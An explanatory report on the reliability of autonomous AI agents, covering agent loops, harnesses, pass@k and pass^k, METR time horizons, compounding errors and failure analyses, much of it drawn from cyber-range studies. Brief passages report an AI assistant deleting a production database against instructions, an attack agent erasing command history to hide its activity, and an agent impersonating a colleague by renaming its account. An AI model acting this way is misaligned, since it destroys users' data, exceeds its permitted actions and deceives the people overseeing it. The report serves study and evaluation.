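# How reliable AI agents are when they work alone, and what tools and human direction change

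## What is being compared

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. At a developer workshop, Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and probe networks for security holes. Some agents work for hours unsupervised, while others work with a person who corrects them. How often they finish a long task depends on the model, the tools it can use, and what people contribute before and during the work.

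### The agent loop

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database. An engineer would list the tables, make a backup, create matching tables in the new database, convert the dates and addresses that the two systems store differently, copy the records, compare the counts, and only then switch the website over. No single step is very hard, but a mistake in the date conversion may go unnoticed for weeks, until invoices go out with the wrong month on them.

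An agent works by exchanging text with a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from the person's request, a list of available tools and a description of the machine. The model then generates either a request to use a tool or a final message. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a final message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

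The record therefore grows with every step, but the model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the record passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. In the migration, the shorter record has to include the early discovery that one table writes dates with the day before the month.

The loop itself does not check that the job is done, so the agent's final message ends the run whether or not it is true. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

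The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. As Anthropic points out, anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and the harness together. A score for "GPT-5" is therefore always a score for GPT-5 in a particular harness. Harnesses differ in how much they let the model decide. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in code, and "agent" for those in which the model directs the steps. For example, a migration script that calls a model only to clean up badly typed addresses is a workflow.

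### Tools and direction

The tools an agent has and who directs it can vary separately, but discussions of "autonomous agents" often conflate them.

The simplest tool is a raw shell, a command line where the agent must write every low-level command itself. For the migration, the agent writes an export command with the right options, reads any error and tries again. With structured tools, the agent names a whole step, such as "copy this table and check the counts", and a function that engineers have already tested carries it out. Structured tools often come with a store of known facts, such as which tables have already moved, so the model doesn't have to search its own long record for them.

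Many products mix the two. According to Bolin, Codex has a general shell tool alongside named tools for updating a plan and searching the web. Small design choices can matter a lot. Anthropic's engineers found that after their agent moved to a different folder, the model made mistakes with relative file paths, whose meaning depends on the current folder. They changed the tool to require full paths, and the model then used it without error.

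People can direct an agent to different degrees. They can give it only a goal, which makes the run unguided. They can write an expert plan before the run, with ordered steps and a check for each. Or they can step in during the run to give a hint, correct the agent or repair its environment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that this is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, and grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unattended in the background all day. It can do less than an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback, but it has more autonomy.

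Applied to the migration, the combinations look like this:

| Who directs | Raw shell | Structured tools |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The agent gets the goal and writes every command | The agent gets the goal and chooses among tested functions |
| A plan from before the run | The agent writes commands to work through an engineer's checklist | The agent works through the checklist by calling functions |
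| A person during the run | An engineer reads the commands and corrects the date format | An engineer approves the final switch; functions do the copying |

An agent in the top right-hand cell is fully autonomous and has excellent tools. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that tests the defences of simulated company networks. The language model plans high-level tasks, specialised components carry them out, and separate services keep track of what the system has learned about the network. No person intervenes, although people put a good deal of expertise into the components beforehand.

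Other studies vary the human direction within the left-hand column. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) compared a fully autonomous agent with a human-assisted one. Both agents could run any command. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) compared unguided runs, runs in which the agent first wrote its own plan, and runs with an expert's plan. Runs with a self-written plan count as unguided here because the plan adds no outside knowledge.

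Mamun and colleagues also object to layers that translate a model's intended actions into working commands. They think such a layer hides failures that matter in practice, such as an agent's inability to recover from its own syntax errors. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn what a model can do by itself with a command line. It applies much less to the company with the database, which can buy or build the better tools.

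### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can ever do a task, and reliability, in the narrow sense that most of the evidence measures, is whether it does the task every time. Anthropic phrases these as "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?" *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, with twelve metrics that also cover how agents respond to reworded instructions and how much damage their failures do. In one of its examples, which is close to the migration, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

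The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of runs that succeed. Its average over all the tasks in a test is pass@1. When an agent attempts a task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, because a business that handles the same request many times needs the same correct result each time.

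Suppose the company rehearses its migration ten times on copies of the data and the agent succeeds in six. The success rate is 60%. There are 120 ways to pick three runs out of the ten. In 20 of these all three runs succeeded, and in 4 all three failed. So pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%, while pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. In general, for n runs with c successes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

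pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate, here 1 − 0.4³ for a rate of 60%, consistently underestimates it. Calculating pass^k the same way, as 0.6³, overestimates it and makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

Researchers compute these figures for each task and then average them, which can hide whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half of the time. But the first has a pass^3 of 50% and the second 12.5%. The first is much easier to use, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. Real agents fall somewhere between. In Yao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model,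 had a pass@1 of about 61% on retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks much more consistently than others.

A more recent experiment measured capability and reliability separately. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, ran GPT-5 three times on each of 30 web security puzzles in three harnesses: a single agent, an agent with an evaluator that scored each action before it ran, and an agent with both an evaluator and a planner. In every harness, GPT-5 solved 19 of the 30 puzzles at least once, a pass@3 of 63%. The number it solved in all three runs rose from 12 with the single agent to 14 with the evaluator and 16 with both additions, which raised pass^3 from 40% to 53%. Replacing the older GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the simplest harness raised the number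 solved at least once from 9 to 19. These results suggest that the model determined how many puzzles the agent could solve and the harness affected how consistently it solved them, though four extra puzzles out of 30 is a small difference to draw conclusions from.

The same paper reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, solved 19 of 30 puzzles with one run per puzzle. That is a pass@1 of 63%, a stronger result than solving 63% within three tries. Many published scores need to be checked for the number of tries allowed before they are compared.

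The right measure depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. Pass@k fits when failures do no harm and a test can pick out the one good result. A company migrating its live database gets only one attempt, so it needs a measure of how consistently the agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the need for reliability grows with autonomy: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, and still be unacceptable on its own.

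### Milestones, challenges and ranges

When most runs of a long task fail, a single pass-or-fail result gives little information. Researchers therefore define intermediate steps, called milestones, and score each one separately. Gioacchini and colleagues divide each of their 33 tasks into milestones and report a progress rate, the share of milestones the agent reached. A language model compares the log of the run with the milestones, and a person can correct the result.

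*Cybench* (2024), a set of security puzzles, gives partial credit differently. The agent answers a series of questions in order, one for each step. This makes the scores finer, but the questions also show the agent what to look for next, so a run with these subtasks is guided.

Many of the tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must find a weakness in a system to recover a hidden string, the flag. Most test one skill on one machine. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines on which the agent must complete a long chain of steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range of 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Depending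 on the measure, the same ten attempts show a capability that no earlier model had, a success rate of 30%, about 69% of the steps completed, or a pass^2 of 7%.

Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from cybersecurity because success there is easy to check and the tasks naturally form chains. The grader described in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) checks whether the submitted answer contains the reference string, or flag, and averages the results of three runs. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) extends such checking to whole networks by collecting evidence from each run. Researchers can also rebuild an isolated network and run the task again, which they cannot do with a live customer database. Answer keys are more of a problem in other fields. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Making cybersecurity tasks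 easy to score sacrifices some realism. The AI Security Institute notes that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Two expectations

Some expect agents to need both structure and human help to be dependable. On structure, Singer and colleagues report that the level at which the model plans matters more than the model's size. In a 2024 comparison by Gioacchini and colleagues, a human-assisted agent succeeded on 64% of tasks, against 21% for the autonomous one.

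A competing view is that stronger models make both kinds of help unnecessary. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) strongly supports this view. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest self-contained tasks on every attempt, with a simple harness and a tight limit on how much text it could process. Each task would take human experts an estimated eight hours or more. A newer version of the model finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier count but still well short of every attempt.

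In *New Paper*, their plain-language summary of the reliability research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that high enough accuracy would solve the problem. They say high-stakes autonomous work requires 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. Ten attempts at a range cannot show whether they are. The second expectation could gain support if the gap between helped and unhelped agents narrowed with each generation of models on the same tasks, in both pass^k and pass@k.

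## How errors add up over a long task

The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to go wrong. In the simplest model, every step succeeds with the same probability p, no step affects the next, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

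### Raw accuracy and repair

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to get the longest task that an agent completes with probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. An agent that is 99.9% accurate per step has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. These two agents would score almost the same on a test made of short tasks, which is why Sinha and colleagues think such tests can make progress look slower than it is.

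If a check after every step catches and repairs 90% of the errors, an agent that errs on 1% of its steps leaves an unrepaired error on only 0.1% of them. Its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90% (0.999^100). Halving the agent's error rate without any check would raise it only to 61%. To reach 90% without the check, the agent would have to make a tenth as many errors.

This is why recovery usually matters more than raw accuracy on long tasks. Over enough steps, some mistakes are nearly certain, and engineers can often add a check without waiting for a better model. But a check helps only with the errors it can detect. In the database migration, comparing record counts would reveal a missing table but not a swapped day and month. If the check misses half of the errors and repairs 90% of the rest, the success rate over 100 steps is about 58%.

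### Measuring length in human time

Real tasks have no agreed number of steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times. For the other tasks, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks. The agent then attempts each task six times, independently. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

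A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is. When agents complete a task, they usually take much less time than people do. The two hours are how long the task would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because the tasks require no background knowledge of a particular company. A task's full length counts only if its parts depend on one another, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

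When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. Models' horizons then began to exceed the length of the tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

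In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

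Models were also improving on work that is hard to score, but from a much lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon figure like 27 hours is less certain than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

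The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

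### The half-life formula

The 50% horizon leaves open how quickly an agent's success falls off on longer tasks, or how much shorter a task must be for the agent to be dependable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. For every minute of work that a task would take a person, the agent runs the same risk of failing. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

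S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is the p^n formula again, with minutes of human work in place of steps, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If T50 is the horizon at a 50% success rate, the horizon at any other rate q is T50 × ln(q)/ln(0.5). A 50% horizon of 27 hours becomes about 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%. At 99.9%, the lowest rate that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan would accept for high-stakes autonomous work, it is just over two minutes.

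Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the newer pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the same formula gives a delay of about 22 months.

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than the formula predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts 19 minutes and METR measured 15, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. The gap is wider for GPT-5. From METR's original 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's original figure was 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays both of METR's figures for GPT-5.

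The table applies both patterns to a 27-hour horizon. The last column assumes a logistic curve like METR's, with the same ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons as GPT-5's.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Curve with GPT-5's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The two columns differ by less than a factor of two at 80% and by about a factor of four at 99%, so the choice of curve matters most for users who need the most reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

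Even the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends on the fitting method. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public data with a different procedure, and the resulting slope for GPT-5 implies a ratio of about 29%. METR's figures give 18%, and a constant hazard would give 32%.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Success also falls more slowly on longer tasks than the half-life formula predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Under the formula, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, which would have given 21% for the longer tasks. In March, success fell from 23% to 13%, while the formula would have predicted about 5%.

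(These figures also imply a 50% horizon of under four hours on OpenAI's own research, far below METR's 27. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such company data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in messy real work.)

One explanation for the slow fall is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, it completes 84% of easy two-hour tasks and 25% of hard ones. With equal numbers of both, the average is 55%. For four-hour tasks, the rates are 71% and 6%, and the average is 38%. A single half-life matched to the two-hour average would predict 30%. The actual average falls more slowly because the agent already fails most of the hard tasks at two hours, so most of its successes are on easy tasks, where its success rate falls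 slowly.

METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So when an agent has an even chance of completing a two-hour task, most of the uncertainty is about whether the task is one it can reliably do.

Another explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. They might recover from early mistakes, or most failures might come from choosing the wrong approach at the start. Ord has moved toward this view, writing in a February 2026 post that Zhao quotes that the hazard rates of AI agents "systematically decline as the task goes on".

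Ord had already pointed out in the original paper that people's success rate falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant hazard, the success rate at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, would be 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the value after four half-lives.) The slower decline may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, or because the average mixes people of different ability.

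We can't tell from a horizon curve which explanation is right. Zhao proved that if a logistic curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon no longer than a quarter of its 50% horizon, it could have come from tasks whose hazards are constant but differ from task to task. The same curve could also have come from tasks on which the hazard rises as the agent works.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard falls during a task, the single run with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the hazard rises, it is shorter.

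Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no evidence of falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first release, including GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, the results pointed to rising risk. Other fits to the same data, which Zhao cites, also point to rising risk. The task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If the risk were constant, it would be four times shorter.

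This doesn't prove that agents get worse as they work. In METR's second, larger release, the evidence for rising risk disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If long tasks are harder from the start, they would produce the same numbers. Zhao recommends testing agents on shortened and full versions of the same task, which METR's data don't include.

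### Steps and hours

The number of steps an agent needs may be a better guide to a task's difficulty than the time a human would take. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 396 tasks. The tasks were split evenly among software, web research and document processing, and among four lengths, from under five minutes of human time to over two hours. With three runs per task in each of two harnesses, the study covered 23,392 runs.

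In the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% and 50.5% on the middle two groups, and 52.1% on the longest. A model's success rate on short tasks did not fully predict its rate on longer ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, while MiniMax M2.5 fell from 93.9% to 82.8%.

How much scores fell on longer tasks varied widely with the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed subtasks, weighted by importance. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

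The p^n formula suggests why. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the agent can read and rewrite whole files at once. Software tasks that take a person the same time needed 15 to 25 calls. If an agent gets 97% of its calls right and any mistake makes the task fail, it will complete a six-call task 83% of the time and a 20-call task 54% of the time. To predict how an agent will do on a new job, a company should probably look first at the number of dependent steps, and then at how long the job takes a person.

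Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than p^n predicts. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They assume that tasks in the third group are about four times as long, so p^n predicts a success rate of 33%, but the model completed 22.2%.

Their full results don't support this as a general rule. With the same factor of four, eight of the ten models did better on those tasks than the formula predicts, although with a factor of two, six did worse than predicted on the second group. The factors are also rough, since tasks that take people 30 minutes to two hours are at least six times as long as tasks that take them under five minutes.

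The paper suggests that the faster fall occurs because errors are correlated, meaning that an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick with it. As evidence, it reports that 25% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on the longest tasks ended before the agent completed the first subtask, up from 1% on the shortest. But an agent that fails at the first subtask hasn't had much time to accumulate errors, so this may only mean that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning.

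At the same error rate per step, correlated errors affect fewer runs than scattered errors, but the affected runs are harder to repair. An agent that errs on 1% of steps, always in clusters of five, starts a cluster on only 0.2% of steps. It gets through 100 steps without an error 82% of the time, compared with 37% if its errors are scattered. A check might repair one bad step, but five bad steps that build on each other leave much more to undo.

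### Errors that lead to more errors

To find out whether an agent's mistakes cause further mistakes, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Almost every model they tested got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

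Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, whereas the p^n formula is based on constant accuracy. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the model's own wrong answers within it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Each increase in the share of planted errors reduced it further. Length had less effect on larger models. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. This is probably because language models learn to continue the patterns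 in a text, and a history full of wrong sums is most naturally followed by another wrong sum.

Models trained to reason at length before answering behaved differently. Qwen3 models with this reasoning switched on were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. It's unclear whether their accuracy didn't drop because of the training or because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns.

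Written reasoning also let models do many more steps in one go. The researchers looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the p^n formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These are all 2025 models, and the longest horizon METR has measured has since grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 27 hours, though on different tasks.

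Asking a model to check itself worked much less well than the idealised check that repairs 90% of errors. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the extra text filled their context windows. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped more. Deleting old turns works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but in the database migration it could remove the note about the date format.

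Adding numbers is very different from real work, where an agent can choose between many actions and often undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore also read annotated records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks, looking for cases where the agent had built on or repeated its own earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, an online shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a test of simulated household chores. These estimates rest on the researchers' reading of the records, so the cause is less clear than in the adding task, where they planted the errors.

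## What goes wrong in unguided runs

Researchers can find where a failed run went wrong by reading the log of what the agent did. Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, did this for 34 everyday programming tasks, such as collecting data from web pages, analysing tables and handling files. They ran each task in three open-source harnesses with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. About half of the 204 runs succeeded.

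Three annotators read the logs of the 104 failed runs and sorted the failures into 19 causes, grouped by stage. At the planning stage, an agent may split the task into the wrong steps, plan steps it can't carry out, or repeat a plan that has already failed. During execution, it may fail to use the tools it has, write faulty code, or run into a missing file or software package. At the response stage, it may lose part of the conversation, answer in the wrong format, or run out of turns.

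In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) collected more than sixty error categories from 27 benchmark and audit papers and grouped them into six clusters: wrong tool calls, plans that break some of their constraints, performance that declines over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions, and benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to. Many of the results they review come from older models such as GPT-4.

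### Irrelevant work

The most detailed figures on wasted effort come from simulated company networks, where the valuable data lies several machines away from the entry point. Singer and colleagues had existing agents attack these networks. The best agent had a raw shell and a prompt that the researchers wrote with a security expert. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2024 or 2025. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90% of the agent's actions were irrelevant, and it carried out 6 to 41% wrongly.

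To classify the actions, Singer and colleagues first mapped the states an attacker could reach in each network, such as access to a particular server, and the actions that lead from one state to the next. They then wrote a reference solution by hand, a minimal list of commands that reaches every goal. An action counted as irrelevant if no command in the reference solution used the same program on the same machine. The researchers also checked by hand that the agent hadn't found a valid route they had missed. They counted a remaining action as correct if it had the right settings and no syntax errors.

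The two percentages are hard to combine because the paper's text gives the 6 to 41% as a share of relevant tasks, while a figure caption gives it as a share of all tasks. If 60% of an agent's tasks were irrelevant and the error figure was 30%, the agent would have got 28% of all its tasks right by the text's definition, but only 10% by the caption's.

The detailed analysis also covers only the two networks where the agent did best, so the waste was probably greater on the others. However, a minimal solution contains no exploration. A human expert who didn't know the network would also try some machines that lead nowhere, as did Singer and colleagues' much more successful system.

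Some of the irrelevant work was plainly pointless, though. One agent tried to hide its activity by deleting the command history on the machine it was working from. Actions like this usually run without an error, so the model sees no sign in the output that they don't help. In the database migration, an agent could spend an hour speeding up the old database, and every command would succeed.

Agents also choose steps that are sensible individually but don't fit together. In one travel-planning test that Albayaydh and colleagues review, GPT-4 often met individual constraints but produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, or about 65% when separate software checked their plans.

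### The right step, done wrongly

When a badly executed step produces an error message, the agent can try again. Mistakes are more serious when the output looks normal. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to count the functions listed on a website. It counted every use of one HTML tag, assuming that the tag marked only functions. Web pages also use that tag for things like navigation, so the code returned the wrong number without raising an error.

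In the network runs, if the agent found a real weakness in a server but wrote the attack incorrectly, the attack failed as though the weakness didn't exist, and the agent couldn't reach the machines beyond that server.

Bad commands are the most visible errors in a log, but many of them follow from earlier mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software, terminal work and bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs by type. Faulty actions made up 45% of these mistakes, but only about a third of the faulty actions were new errors rather than results of earlier ones. Among reasoning mistakes, 69% were new.

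The share of each failure type therefore depends on what researchers count. *Aegis* (2025), an analysis of 142 failed runs, counts only the first subtask an agent fails and leaves out slips the agent corrects. Singer and colleagues count every action, so one wrong belief can add dozens of irrelevant actions to the total.

Rahman and colleagues also measured how strongly errors cluster. In software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this clustering may come from tasks that are hard throughout, which would produce many errors even if none of them caused another.

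### Lost facts

As the record of a run grows, the important facts make up a smaller share of what the model processes. In one of Singer and colleagues' runs, 108 commands produced a record of 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A single command added more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

The usual signs in a log are reread files and repeated work. In one study that Albayaydh and colleagues review, web agents succeeded on 40 to 50% of short tasks, but on less than 10% when the same tasks were placed in a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context window. They failed mainly because they lost track of the original goal and got stuck in loops.

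If the harness shortens the record of a run, the new version may contain no sign of what is missing, so the model has no reason to look for it. A harness fault at this step can easily look like a weakness in the model. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which mismatched settings made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, and the harness kept only a short fragment of the record instead. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns.

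A run may fail even when the agent's summary works. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In one harness, none of the 71 scored runs that used summaries succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the runs without them. This doesn't show that summaries cause failure, since harder tasks also produce longer records.

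### Repeated attempts

Lu and colleagues describe an agent that looked up a column in a table and got an error because of an extra space in the column's name. It tried to fetch the whole row instead and got an empty result. It kept failing until it reached its limit on attempts. Printing the column names would probably have solved the problem, but the agent didn't use the errors to work out what was wrong.

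Allowing more attempts helped only up to a point. In one of the three harnesses, no run succeeded within two turns, the success rate rose quickly between three and ten turns, and further turns added very little.

The 2026 models in Desai and colleagues' tests rarely retried an identical call immediately, but they often returned to calls they had made earlier. In an open-source harness running seven models, 32% of tool calls duplicated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. One run contained 877 identical calls in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest string of identical calls grew.

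An agent can also get stuck waiting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

Evidence of a mistake is often already in the log. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An annotator who knows that a run failed will find such evidence more easily than an agent in the middle of it. But Sinha and colleagues' adding experiment suggests that agents also carry on because models tend to continue the pattern in their record,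 including mistakes.

Outside feedback makes a large difference to whether agents catch and fix their mistakes. When agents in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed a mistake, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In software tasks, the agents failed to catch the mistake by reasoning 76% of the time, yet they solved 72% of the tasks because tests exposed the problem and confirmed the repair. In terminal tasks, the agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat these comparisons as preliminary because the samples are small.

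### Giving up early

Some agents stop while there is still something to try, so they get no further output that could correct them. In one of Singer and colleagues' runs, an agent used nine commands to find the web servers, tried three unrelated attacks and stopped. Another system never ran more than six commands.

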